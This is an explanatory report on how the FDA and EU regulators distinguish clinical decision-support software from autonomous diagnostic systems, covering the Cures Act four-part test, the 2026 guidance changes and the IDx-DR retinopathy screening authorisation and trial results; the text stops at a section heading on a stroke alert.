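# How regulators separate decision support from autonomous decision making

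## Decision support, autonomous decisions and the basic terms

Regulators in the United States and the European Union treat medical software that helps a person make a decision differently from software that makes the decision itself. Working out which kind a given product is has become a large part of their job.

A decision support program might match a heart failure patient's disease stage to clinical guidelines and list treatments for a doctor to consider, such as drugs, an implanted device, surgery or lifestyle changes. The doctor can choose from the list or ignore it. Another program, IDx-DR, analyses photographs that staff at an ordinary clinic take of a diabetic patient's eyes, and determines whether the patient should see an eye specialist now or be tested again later. Nobody at the clinic has to know how to read the photographs. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance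 from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), lists the heart failure program among products that are not medical devices, so long as the doctor can check the basis for its recommendations. IDx-DR is a medical device, which the FDA authorised in April 2018. It was the first to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image, according to Reuters' *U.S. FDA approves AI device to detect diabetic eye disease* (2018).

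### What depends on the line

The largest consequence of the distinction is that it can determine whether the FDA regulates a product at all. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. Software qualifies if it meets four criteria. The last is that a health professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and so does not have to rely primarily on it. The FDA calls this software "non-device CDS" (clinical decision support), and its maker can sell it without applying to the agency.

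Regulation covers a great deal of software that is decision support in the everyday sense. A program that examines an image and offers the doctor a ranked list of possible diagnoses only advises, but the FDA counts it as a device because it analyses a medical image. A program that searches a patient's record for signs of sepsis and raises an alarm is also a device, partly because it supports a time-critical decision, meaning one so urgent that the doctor is unlikely to have time to check the reasoning. The term "autonomous system" is narrower and covers only systems whose output takes effect without a qualified person first reviewing the individual case.

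The FDA also chooses not to enforce device requirements in some cases where they legally apply, a policy known as enforcement discretion. For example, software that recommends one specific antibiotic instead of a list strictly fails the criteria for exemption. However, the agency does not intend to enforce the requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria.

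A buyer can learn almost nothing about a product's legal position from the phrase "decision support" in a brochure. For example, the *IDx-DR* entry in AccessGUDID, the US government's public database of devices, puts the eye test in a category of software that provides "interpretive results for clinical decision support".

The distinction also affects how much evidence a maker must produce. The maker of non-device software submits no trial to the FDA, although the agency recommends that it describe its methods and validation to the doctors who will use it. For IDx-DR, the company ran a study with 900 patients at 10 primary care sites. According to the FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, the camera operators had to attest that they had never photographed an eye before. This requirement made sense because people without that experience were going to run the test.

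Decision support and autonomous systems also differ in which professionals they require. A treatment list requires a licensed professional with the time and training to weigh it. IDx-DR allows screening without an eye specialist, but still involves a doctor. The FDA restricts it to prescription use, and the labelling instructs physicians to review the results and advise patients about referral. A family doctor who cannot grade a retina can read the result but cannot check whether it is correct.

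When a patient is harmed, courts decide who pays under malpractice and product liability rules, which vary from place to place, rather than under device law. The distinction between decision support and autonomous decisions still affects the arguments each side can make. The maker of software that lists treatments can point to a doctor whose job was to exercise independent judgement. If IDx-DR misses a case, it is much harder to blame a doctor who had no means of seeing the disease, so a claimant has more reason to pursue the manufacturer.

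### Devices, intended use and risk class

In US law, a medical device is roughly any product, including software, other than a drug that its maker intends for diagnosing, treating, curing, mitigating or preventing disease. Because the definition depends on purpose, products that use the same technique can be classified differently. For example, the FDA says that software that analyses images of the retina to control entry to a secure building is not a device, but IDx-DR, which also analyses images of the retina, is a device.

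Regulators therefore put weight on a product's *intended use*, which is what the maker says or shows the product is for. eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), the federal rule, defines it as the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for the labelling. Evidence of that intent can come from the label, advertising, sales representatives' statements to customers, the product's design or the circumstances of its distribution. A company therefore gains little by leaving a claim off the label if its sales staff make it in person.

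Makers can also state a narrower purpose, called an indication for use. The FDA's *Classify Your Medical Device* gives the example of a scalpel, whose intended use is to cut tissue and whose indication might be "for making incisions in the cornea". European law has the parallel term "intended purpose", which regulators take from the label, the instructions, the promotional material and the maker's clinical evaluation.

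A product that counts as a device belongs to a risk class, the legal category that sets how much scrutiny it gets. The FDA has sorted about 1,700 generic types of device into three classes, and its *Regulatory Controls* lists what each class entails. Class I, which includes manual toothbrushes, is subject to general controls, such as registering the producer and reporting adverse events, with exemptions for many simple products. Class II adds special controls for each type of device, such as a performance standard or a requirement for certain clinical data. Clinical mercury thermometers are in class II, and so is IDx-DR. Class III, which includes implanted pacemakers, normally requires premarket approval, the most demanding route. The FDA put IDx-DR in class II even though no specialist checks its reading of an eye, so autonomy alone does not place a device in class III. The EU has four classes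 (I, IIa, IIb and III) and classifies diagnostic software largely by how much harm a wrong decision could do.

### Review before sale

Premarket review is the check a device must pass before its maker may sell it. Three versions are relevant to this report, two American and one European.

Under the 510(k) route, named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a maker must show that its new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on the market, known as the predicate. According to the FDA's *Premarket Notification 510(k)*, the two must have the same intended use. Their technology may differ if the differences do not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness and data show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The agency usually decides within 90 days. A company with a new program for detecting diabetic retinopathy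 could name IDx-DR as its predicate, but it would have to file again to sell the same program for a different intended use.

De Novo is the route for a device with no predicate. US law automatically puts a new type of device into class III, even if its risk is low, and a De Novo request asks the FDA to move it to a lower class. *De Novo Pre-Submission Meetings* (2023), a briefing from the US National Institutes of Health, describes the review as a "standalone determination", in which the agency judges the device on its own evidence, without comparing it to another device. The FDA grants the request if general controls, alone or with special controls, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, and the probable benefits outweigh the probable risks. The grant creates a new device type in class I or II, and later makers can use the new device as a predicate, as the FDA's *De Novo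 Classification Request* sets out. The maker of IDx-DR filed a De Novo request on 12 January 2018, and the FDA granted it three months later. That grant created the category "retinal diagnostic software device" and set special controls that also apply to later products of that type.

In the European Union, member states designate independent organisations, called notified bodies, to assess makers and their products against the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017. For most devices, no central agency does this work. The maker of most class I devices declares compliance itself. From class IIa upwards, the maker needs a certificate from a notified body before it can put the CE mark on the product and sell it. The maker of an eye-screening program in one of those higher classes would apply to a notified body and pay it to audit the company's quality system and examine the technical file.

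### Over-reliance, agents and drift

All of these procedures come before sale. Three further terms concern what happens when people work alongside the software.

Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on an automated suggestion. The FDA distinguishes errors of commission, where the user follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, where the user fails to act because nothing prompted them to. A doctor makes the first kind of error by prescribing the drug at the top of a list even though the patient's notes record a bad reaction to it, and the second by overlooking a dangerous drug interaction because no warning appeared. The FDA says the bias grows under time pressure, so it does not accept software for urgent decisions as non-device CDS.

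An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools such as record systems, email or ordering software. After a patient leaves hospital, for example, an agent might read the discharge summary, notice that a blood test is due, order it, and write to the patient with the date. Unlike the treatment list, which gives a doctor one output to consider, the agent produces several, and some are actions. The FDA considered such systems in a discussion paper of August 2026. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports the agency's comment that some agents may not be devices while others could be, depending on what they do. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency also asked whether reduced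 opportunities for human review call for extra oversight. The FDA's own page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance.

Autonomy drift is a rise in a system's de facto autonomy while its formal status stays the same. Formal status is the category the system holds on paper, through its label, class or authorisation. De facto autonomy is how far the software's output determines the outcome in actual use, regardless of who signs the decision. For example, doctors at a clinic that installs the heart failure list might compare each list with the patient's notes in the first month, but two years later accept the top entry within seconds almost every time. The software's formal status is still decision support, and its code may not have changed.

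### Capability, permission, label and use

Arguments about whether a system is "autonomous" often go wrong because people are answering four different questions. A hypothetical agent that a hospital buys to prepare medication orders can show how they differ.

The system can fill in an order correctly and operate the hospital's ordering software, so it could send the order as well as draft it. Testing establishes these abilities, regardless of what anyone has authorised the system to do.

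The law limits what the agent is permitted to do, and within that limit the hospital sets its own limits through its policies and the access rights of the agent's account. For example, an administrator might allow the account only to save drafts, but changing one setting would let it send orders too.

On the label, the maker has written that the agent drafts orders "for review and approval by a physician". This is a statement of purpose. People quote such statements as if they were observations of what physicians do, which is probably the most common of the four confusions.

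The system's role also depends on what people let it do in practice. The doctors may open each draft, or they may approve forty at the end of a shift without opening any. The label and access rights would be the same in both cases.

Most legal tests are based on the label. Each of the four US criteria for decision support contains the word "intended", and both the risk class and the choice of predicate depend on intended use. This is reasonable, because a regulator has to decide before a product goes on sale, when there is no use to observe. US law also leaves health professionals considerable freedom to use an authorised device in ways its maker never claimed. Under the federal rule on intended use, a firm's knowledge that providers are using its device for an unapproved purpose is not enough, on its own, to show that the firm intends that purpose.

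The label matters most, but a product's design can also count as evidence of intent. The FDA considers the level of automation and the urgency of the decision when it judges whether a professional could review a recommendation. That judgment is based on the product and its expected setting. It does not cover whether doctors on a particular ward still review the recommendations, and drift happens when they gradually stop.

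The best way to classify a product is to start with the legal tests, which determine its formal status from its intended use. The second step is to place it on a scale of autonomy, because products in the same legal category can leave very different amounts of work to people. If the product is an agent, each of its actions needs to go through both steps, since drafting a message and sending an order may be classified differently. The last step is to compare the resulting classification with how the product is actually used, which requires records of what reviewers did with its output.

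## Applying the FDA's four-part test for decision support

The US test for decision support is in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Congress added it through the 21st Century Cures Act, which became law on 13 December 2016 and took five kinds of software out of the definition of a medical device. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a set of slides by two FDA officials, list the five: software for running a health facility, software for healthy living, electronic patient records, software that stores or displays data, and clinical decision support. Decision support leaves the definition only if it meets all of these criteria:

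1. Inputs: the software does not take in or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or signals and patterns from systems such as heart monitors.
2. Medical information: it displays, analyses or prints information about a patient, or general information such as treatment guidelines.
3. Recommendations: it supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
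4. Independent review: it enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation, and the maker does not intend the professional to rely primarily on it.

The statute leaves some of its key terms undefined. For instance, "signal acquisition system" appears nowhere else in the Act, according to the law firm Akin Gump's commentary *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* (2022). The FDA provides the detail in guidance, which it last reissued on 29 January 2026. The guidance does not bind the agency or the industry, and a maker may take another approach if the product still satisfies the statute. The criteria apply to each function of a product separately, so one program can combine exempt decision support with a regulated device function.

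### Inputs: images, signals and patterns

Criterion 1 depends only on what goes into the software. A medical image can be a scan, an X-ray or a photograph of the skin, and even an ordinary photograph becomes one when software analyses it for a medical purpose. A signal is the raw response of a laboratory instrument or a sensor, such as the heart's electrical activity picked up by chest leads. A pattern is a series of measurements, such as the trace on a heart monitor, and the FDA also counts a genetic sequence as one. IDx-DR, the eye-screening program, fails this criterion because it analyses photographs of the retina, whether or not a doctor checks its result.

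Whether software that uses blood sugar readings is a device depends partly on how often the readings are taken. The FDA treats a single glucose result from a laboratory as medical information. A program that uses such results from the record of a patient with pre-diabetes to list possible next steps, such as more frequent visits, can be non-device CDS. A program that reads a continuous glucose monitor every 30 minutes to catch low blood sugar is a device, because repeated readings form a pattern.

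The agency accepts that sampling ranges from single to continuous, and it gives no cut-off, only examples that serve as a rough guide. Software that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and suggests several options for intravenous fluids can pass. Software that analyses hourly oxygen and heart rate readings fails, even if it takes them from the patient's record. How the software uses the samples also matters. A few blood tests over 24 hours for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, count as a pattern if the software uses them to estimate the size of a heart attack.

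In January 2026 the FDA added that vital signs from separate clinical encounters generally do not form a pattern by themselves. In the FDA law blog post *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) call this "more a clarification than a real change".

The distinction is clearer in radiology. The guidance describes a program that uses a radiologist's written findings to draft a summary for the patient's report, including a suggested diagnosis. If the program also analyses the scan or takes measurements from it, it fails criterion 1. The version that uses only written findings works from a specialist's reading of the scan rather than the raw data.

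This rule is easy to apply, but it is a poor measure of how autonomous software is. Software that gives a radiologist a ranked list of possible diagnoses from a scan fails, even though the radiologist can look at the same scan and disagree. Software that reads a patient's notes and names a single drug passes, though it must still meet the other criteria.

### Medical information

Criterion 2 covers the information that exempt software may use, such as symptoms, test results, discharge summaries, published studies, guidelines and approved drug labels. In earlier guidance, the FDA (2022) limited patient information to the kind that professionals normally exchange in a clinical conversation. Developers had trouble with this limit because, as Gonzalez and Newberger note, nobody could say what is "normally" exchanged. Since January 2026, patient information no longer has to meet that limit and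 can qualify if "well-understood and accepted sources", such as textbooks and peer-reviewed literature, support its relevance to the patient's care.

The FDA gives the example of a program that predicts cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. These inputs are all medical information, but the program fails criteria 1 and 2 if the maker adds genetic variants with no established relevance to the prediction. The radiology program fails criterion 2 if it bases its diagnosis on sources that nobody can verify.

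This criterion favours knowledge that medicine has already accepted. A model might find a real but unexplained link between the timing of a patient's past appointments and kidney failure, but that link would be hard to fit under the criterion. Covington's client alert on the 2026 guidance lists novel data sources, proprietary algorithms and emerging evidence among the matters the FDA left open.

### Recommendations to a health professional

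Under criterion 3, the software's user must be a health professional, which the FDA defines broadly to include nurses, pharmacists, social workers and technologists as well as doctors. Software that makes recommendations to patients or their carers is a device, however good its explanations are. One example in the guidance is a calculator that tells a diabetic patient how much insulin to take with a meal. The FDA declines to enforce device requirements against some patient software under other policies, but that software does not qualify as non-device CDS.

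The output must also leave the professional a choice. The FDA accepts a list of options, a ranked list or a list of next steps. It sets no limit on how strongly a ranking may favour the first entry. A "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive" fails the test because, in the agency's view, it directs the professional's judgement instead of supporting it.

The FDA held the same view in 2022 and applied it strictly. It counted a risk score as a specific output, along with any message that a patient "may exhibit signs" of a disease. The 2026 guidance keeps this interpretation but adds enforcement discretion for software that meets the other criteria and gives the only clinically appropriate option. Such software is still legally a device, but its maker can sell it without meeting the requirements for devices.

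Commentators sometimes blur the distinction between software that is not a device and device software for which the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, another law firm's commentary, states that software with a single recommendation "can be considered non-device CDS". But at a town hall for industry in March 2026, FDA officials said that a single risk score falls under enforcement discretion if giving one score is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, according to the transcript, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026). The difference matters to a maker because the FDA can withdraw a policy of discretion without any change in the law.

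The guidance describes seven products that benefit from the policy and, for each, at least one altered version that does not. Faruq and Deoras identify the criterion that each altered version fails.

| Product the FDA leaves alone | Altered version it oversees | Criterion failed |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular events | Predicts an event in the next 24 hours | 4 |
| Drafts a treatment plan for cognitive impairment | Also analyses a PET brain scan | 1 |
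| Recommends one antibiotic from symptoms and history | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | 1 |
| Summarises a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis | Also analyses the image | 1 |
| Offers several possible diagnoses, or one if the others are highly improbable | Establishes a definitive diagnosis from images or waveforms | 1, and it directs judgement |
| Picks a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Picks a pathway for acute back pain after an injury | 4 |
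| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements | 4 |

In these pairs, a product's column depends on the data the software reads and how much time the professional has. Giving a single answer almost never moves a product into the second column, since products in the first column can do that too.

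Wording can also affect whether the FDA treats software as a device. In 2022 the FDA classified any software that identifies a specific approved chemotherapy drug from a patient's diagnosis and biopsy as a device. The 2026 guidance replaces that example with a non-device one, in which software uses the same information to identify a patient as belonging to the population for which a chemotherapy drug is approved. A cancer doctor might see nearly the same message in both cases, but the software in the newer example matches the patient to a drug's official label and leaves the doctor to draw the conclusion.

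### A basis the professional can review

Criterion 4 is the one that deals directly with the human role. To satisfy it, the FDA recommends that the maker disclose:

- the purpose of the software, and the professionals and patients it is for;
- the medical information it needs, how to obtain that information, why it is relevant and what quality the data must have;
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated the algorithm, covering the general approach, the data and the results of clinical studies, so that a professional can judge whether it suits the patients at hand;
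- for each patient, the relevant facts and anything unknown, such as missing or corrupted data.

The third item is less demanding than it was. In 2022 the FDA recommended a summary of the software's "logic or methods". Now it recommends a summary of the general approach, at a level of detail that suits the user, which "could include" the logic or methods. It also warns makers against information overload. Gonzalez and Newberger welcome the change because, in their view, the earlier recommendations seemed almost impossible to meet and pressured companies to reveal trade secrets. A shorter explanation is more likely to be read, but it gives a sceptical doctor less to check.

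Disclosure alone can determine whether a product is a device. The guidance describes a program that lists treatment options for kidney failure. It names the practice guidelines behind the list, shows how the patient's details match them and indicates any missing data, so it satisfies criterion 4. Another program lists follow-up options after a mammogram. Its use is no more urgent, and its maker states that the algorithm was trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. The FDA still classes it as a device because the maker does not adequately disclose which information the program uses, how the cases were spread across sites and ethnic groups, or which variables most influenced a recommendation.

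The guidance mentions AI only as one of the methods a maker might describe. When asked about large language models at the town hall, an FDA official said software that uses one may meet criterion 4 if it sufficiently enables independent review. The official gave no example of such software.

#### Urgency

A professional also needs time to use what the maker discloses, so the exclusion of time-critical software belongs under criterion 4. A program that predicts cardiovascular events in general can therefore benefit from enforcement discretion, but one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours cannot.

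The FDA does not treat 24 hours as a threshold. At the town hall, it explained that the example fails because the professional would not have time to consider the basis of the prediction, and that other software predicting harm within 24 hours might pass. Use in intensive care does not by itself make a product a device, and an alert can be non-device CDS if it leaves enough time for review. The maker therefore has to work out how much time a professional would have in the setting where the software will run, but the FDA gives no figure for how much is enough.

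The FDA also used to consider urgency under criterion 3. Its January 2026 revision removed urgency from that criterion and moved the discussion of automation bias to criterion 4. Covington concludes that this changes little in practice because urgent software was already a device and remains one, and Gonzalez and Newberger reach the same conclusion.

Moving urgency to criterion 4 fits the FDA's new policy on single outputs. Under that policy, the FDA overlooks a failure under criterion 3 if the software meets every other criterion. A 24-hour heart risk score gives a single output, but its urgency makes it fail criterion 4 as well, so the policy does not cover it.

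### Whether disclosure shows that anyone reviews

Criterion 4 concerns what the maker intends and what the software enables, so the kidney failure program remains non-device clinical decision support even in a hospital where doctors always accept the first option. What the law can do when actual use departs from what the maker intended is a separate question.

In its kidney example, the FDA says the professional "is expected to have sufficient time and training" to understand the guidelines. This expectation is set before the product is sold, and nobody has to confirm on the ward that it is met.

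Usability testing could provide some evidence about behaviour, but the guidance says only that developers may need it "in some cases". At the town hall, someone asked what kind of test would show adequate independent review. The FDA replied that it has no specific recommendations but may ask for information on usability testing if it doubts that a product meets criterion 4.

A software maker could give doctors a set of cases in which some recommendations are wrong and count how many of the errors they correct. This would test much more than whether doctors can find and understand the explanation. But doctors would know they were being watched, so the result would not measure how many errors they correct after dozens of recommendations on a night shift.

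Disclosure is still worth requiring because a doctor cannot check the mammogram program's reasoning unless the maker reveals which information it used. But disclosure is weak evidence that the doctor actually checks it.

### How the guidance changed from 2017 to 2026

The FDA issued a first draft of the guidance in December 2017 and a revised draft in September 2019. The 2019 draft was more lenient in some respects than any version since. Akin Gump describes a plan to sort software by how important its information was to a decision and how serious the patient's condition was. The agency would not have enforced device requirements for software, such as a program suggesting likely allergens, that only informed the care of patients whose condition was not serious. It proposed similar leniency for some software that patients use themselves.

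The final guidance of September 2022 included neither policy. The FDA said in the Federal Register that comments had led it to drop the risk categories, which came from an international forum of regulators. The final version covered only the criteria for exemption, which the FDA now interpreted more narrowly. It introduced the restrictions on urgent decisions and risk scores under criterion 3.

Commissioner Marty Makary presented the revision of 6 January 2026 as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The FDA reissued the guidance on 29 January to delete leftover references to time-critical decisions from its discussion of criterion 3. Neither version restored the 2019 leniency towards patient software.

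Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA's priorities for fiscal 2027 include final guidance on AI-enabled devices and draft advice on generative AI, the subject of the discussion paper it released in August.

### Objections to the FDA's reading

Many of the objections date from 2022, when critics argued that the FDA had added conditions that Congress never wrote. King & Spalding's *FDA’s Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance*, a law firm's analysis, argues from the statute's text that software meets Criterion 3 if it supports or provides recommendations to a professional. The statute has no separate condition about urgency, risk scores or the number of options.

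The CDS Coalition, whose members include software developers, petitioned the FDA to rescind the guidance (Fox, *CDS Coalition requests FDA rescind final decision support guidance*). The coalition charged that the FDA was attempting an "end run around" the Cures Act, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Barbara Evans, a law professor, filed a second petition in July 2023 (McCarty, 2023, *FDA’s guidance for clinical decision support draws second request for withdrawal*).

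The Cures Act lets the government bring exempt software back under regulation if the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. In an April 2024 letter, Senator Bill Cassidy complained that the FDA had expanded its authority without showing any such likelihood (Senate HELP Committee, 2024). But the Cures Act provision applies to software that has already met the four criteria, and the dispute is about which software meets them.

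Although some in the industry objected, MedTech Dive reports that Bayesian Health, which makes sepsis-detection software, and the Mayo Clinic found the guidance's clarity helpful. Both were working on products that the guidance plainly treats as devices, so they probably had less to lose than a company hoping for an exemption.

The textual objection has been weaker since January 2026, because urgency now counts only under criterion 4. It has a basis in the statute there, since a professional who has no time cannot independently review anything. The objection is still a good one for single outputs. According to Covington, the FDA seemed to rely heavily on the plural "recommendations" in the statute, and it has not changed that interpretation, only stopped enforcing it in some cases. Gonzalez and Newberger find it unclear why the agency did not accept that these products meet criterion 3.

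Cooley objects that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with only one paper, published in 2004 by the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. Cassidy asked in a letter what evidence the agency had reviewed. The criticism of that citation is fair, although other research exists on how well people review automated advice.

Evidence of automation bias matters less to the argument about urgency than to the rule against single outputs. The argument about lack of time would hold even if automation bias did not exist. In 2022 the FDA cited a paper on automation bias for the claim that people accept a single answer more readily than a list. The 2026 guidance deletes that claim and cites the same paper for the effect of urgency. It keeps the rule against single outputs but no longer gives a psychological reason for it.

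Other critics worry that the 2026 revision allows too much. Gonzalez and Newberger suggest that the FDA may have put innovation ahead of patient safety, because risk scores and likely diagnoses can endanger patients if nobody has validated them properly. They also find it unusual that the agency made such changes without seeking public comment. (Akin Gump had been surprised in 2022 that the FDA tightened the rules without issuing a new draft first.)

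One argument for the revision is that the old rule pushed developers to offer a list even when only one option was appropriate, which Covington points out made it hard to follow good clinical practice. Adding a poor option to a good one does not make a patient safer. The revision also keeps the limits on images, unproven inputs and urgent decisions. But validation remains a concern, because the maker of a cardiovascular risk score can now sell it without showing its studies to the FDA, so the doctor who reads the disclosures may be the first outsider to assess them.

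The guidance does not define "clinically appropriate", as Covington notes, so the maker judges whether its own product meets the condition that only one option be clinically appropriate. The FDA applies the condition loosely in its examples. The back pain program chooses between conservative management and referral to a surgeon, which doctors often weigh against each other. The antibiotic program names one drug, though many infections respond to several. The examples make sense only if the condition applies to each individual patient, after the software has ruled out the alternatives. In that case, the software's exemption from enforcement depends on its own finding that only one option is appropriate.

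A maker can ask the FDA for advice, either by formally asking whether its product is a device or by meeting with the agency before any submission, but it does not have to. If it wrongly decides that its product is not a device, it is selling an unauthorised device. The FDA can then act, but only after learning of the problem.

The guidance's example of a program that suggests diagnoses is a better model. The program shows several diagnoses when several are plausible, and only one when the alternatives are "highly improbable". A maker that adopted this design could record why the software excluded each alternative, so both the doctor and the FDA could check the reasons.

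## Authorising software that decides alone: diabetic retinopathy screening

In April 2018, the FDA granted IDx's request to let clinics use its IDx-DR software without a specialist reading the images (De Novo decision DEN180001). Because the software analyses images, it would have needed FDA review even if a doctor had remained in charge of the reading. IDx is now Digital Diagnostics, and the product is now called LumineticsCore.

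Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the small blood vessels of the retina. It often causes no symptoms until it threatens sight. Early treatment prevents most of the vision loss, so doctors recommend regular eye examinations for people with diabetes.

### One question under fixed conditions

IDx-DR determines only whether a patient has more than mild diabetic retinopathy, a category that includes macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. Ophthalmologists already use this threshold to decide which patients need a specialist's evaluation and which can return in a year.

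Each of the software's two findings has its own recommendation, either "refer to an eye care professional" or "rescreen in 12 months" (American Academy of Ophthalmology [AAO], 2018). If the photographs are too poor, the software reports insufficient quality instead.

The authorisation also limits the software to adults with diabetes who have no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and the labelling describes them as having no visual symptoms. It allows only one camera model, the Topcon NW400. The operator takes two photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and one on the macula, the area of sharpest vision.

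In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018), one algorithm checks the focus, exposure and field of view of the photographs, and the operator retakes them if they fail. After three failed attempts, the operator widens the pupils with eye drops and can try three more times. Separate detectors then search for typical signs of the disease, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. A final algorithm combines their outputs into one finding for the patient.

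These restrictions cover some of what a specialist would do, such as rejecting a blurred photograph or noticing that a patient needed a different test. But a specialist might also notice another disease, and the restrictions do not make up for that. For example, the label carries a warning that IDx-DR does not detect glaucoma. In the trial, 11 patients had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software referred only five of them.

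### The pivotal trial

IDx funded the trial and designed it with advice from the FDA. A contractor locked the software before the trial began and withheld the results from the company until the trial ended. Clinic staff had four hours of training.

After the software produced its result, a professional photographer took wider, three-dimensional photographs of the same patient's eyes, along with a scan that measures the thickness of the retina. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote without seeing the software's output. This reference standard was demanding because the photographs covered more than twice as much of the retina as those the software analysed. An almost identical version of the software had reached a sensitivity of 97% in a laboratory test in which experts graded the same images as the software.

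Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Of the 900 people who enrolled, 892 completed the procedures. Forty had no usable grade from the reading centre and another 33 had no usable result from the software, which left 819. The software flagged 173 of the 198 people with more than mild disease, a sensitivity of 87.4%. It cleared 556 of the other 621, a specificity of 89.5%.

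The FDA's decision summary gives performance thresholds of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, and both results are higher. The formal statistical test was easier to pass because, as Abràmoff and colleagues state in their methods, it had to rule out only a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. Their 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below 85%. The interval for specificity is entirely above 82.5%.

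The published paper gives slightly different headline figures, 87.2% for sensitivity and 90.7% for specificity. The FDA's headline figures are simple proportions of the patients in the trial, while the paper's figures come from a statistical model that the investigators specified in advance. Partway through the trial, they began recruiting people with poorly controlled blood sugar to find enough cases of the disease. The model estimates what specificity would have been without that extra recruitment. It makes no such correction for sensitivity, which therefore hardly changes. The FDA's summary reports both sets of figures.

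Of the 852 patients with a reference grade, 96.1% got a usable result from the software. Reaching that rate required eye drops for 23.6% of patients. The FDA's summary gives the number of patients without a result as 33 in one place and 38 in another, but the 96.1% is based on 33. Ten of those 33 had more than mild disease, which supports the label's instruction to retest or refer anyone who gets no result.

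Most of the missed cases were relatively mild. The software flagged everyone at or above level 43 on the reading centre's severity scale, where "more than mild" begins at level 35. But it missed three of the 19 patients whose scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina.

Abràmoff and colleagues point out that ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly in earlier studies had average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against the same severity scale. The trial did not test ophthalmologists on its own patients, so this comparison is indirect.

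### What the figures mean for 1,000 patients

The effect of these error rates depends on how common the disease is. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports a prevalence of 12.3% in a rival product's trial, which did not seek out sicker patients. The table applies the published figures for IDx-DR to 1,000 patients who get a result, assuming a prevalence of 12%.

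| | Told to see a specialist | Told to return in 12 months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than mild disease | 105 | 15 | 120 |
| No disease or mild disease | 82 | 798 | 880 |
| Total | 187 | 813 | 1,000 |

The software misses 15 people with the disease and refers 82 without it. The positive predictive value, the share of referred patients who have the disease, is 105 out of 187, or 56%. The negative predictive value, the share of cleared patients who do not have the disease, is 798 out of 813, or 98%.

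In the trial, the positive predictive value was 72.7%, mainly because about 24% of the patients had the disease. A clinic with healthier patients can expect a larger share of its referrals to be unnecessary, even if the software performs as it did in the trial. The clinic would also have to photograph about 1,041 people to get 1,000 results, and the other 41 would need a retest or a referral.

### The special controls

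FDA's *Medical Devices; Ophthalmic Devices; Classification of the Retinal Diagnostic Software Device* (2022) added the special controls for IDx-DR's device type to the federal regulations as 21 CFR 886.1100. According to eCFR's *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices* (2026), the maker of any such device must:

1. analyse the hazards and document the software, including its algorithms, its image requirements, its cybersecurity and its handling of component failures;
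2. provide clinical data on sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values under the expected conditions of use, and measure how results vary with the operator and the camera;
3. provide a training programme on taking good photographs;
4. test how that training affects users' performance;
5. write a protocol that describes how much technical change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness;
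6. supply labelling with instructions, trial results and warnings, including that the device gives "a screening diagnosis only" and that follow-up care is critical.

The second, third and fourth controls matter most when software decides alone. A poorly trained operator would mostly cause delay if a specialist reviewed every photograph. Without that review, the operator's work directly affects the finding, so the maker has to test the software and its users together.

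The fifth control determines when the maker must seek FDA review again. Under its protocol, IDx must file a new 510(k) submission before selling a device changed beyond a stated level.

None of the six requires the maker to measure accuracy in clinics after the product goes on sale. The general duty to report adverse events still applies, but it is poorly suited to missed cases, because a patient with a false negative result may not learn of the disease for years and may never connect it with the test.

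### Why it is in class II

The FDA based its reasoning on what happens after each kind of error, according to the summary that Innolitics reproduces. A false positive sends the patient to an eye examination that guidelines already recommend every year. A false negative delays treatment, but the disease usually progresses slowly, and the patient should have another test in a year. The FDA also expected some of the missed patients to see an eye specialist anyway.

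The last argument is weaker than the others. Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy* quotes Malvina Eydelman, the FDA official responsible for eye devices, who justified the product partly by noting that about half of patients do not see an eye doctor each year. The people who gain most from screening at an ordinary clinic are therefore the least likely to have a specialist correct a false negative.

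Repeat screening adds protection only over time. In a separate consistency test, 23 of 24 participants got the same output all ten times. A second test on the same day would therefore probably repeat a mistake, but a test a year later could catch the disease if it has progressed.

The classification would be much harder to defend for a disease that can cause permanent harm within hours.

### A stroke alert from the same year

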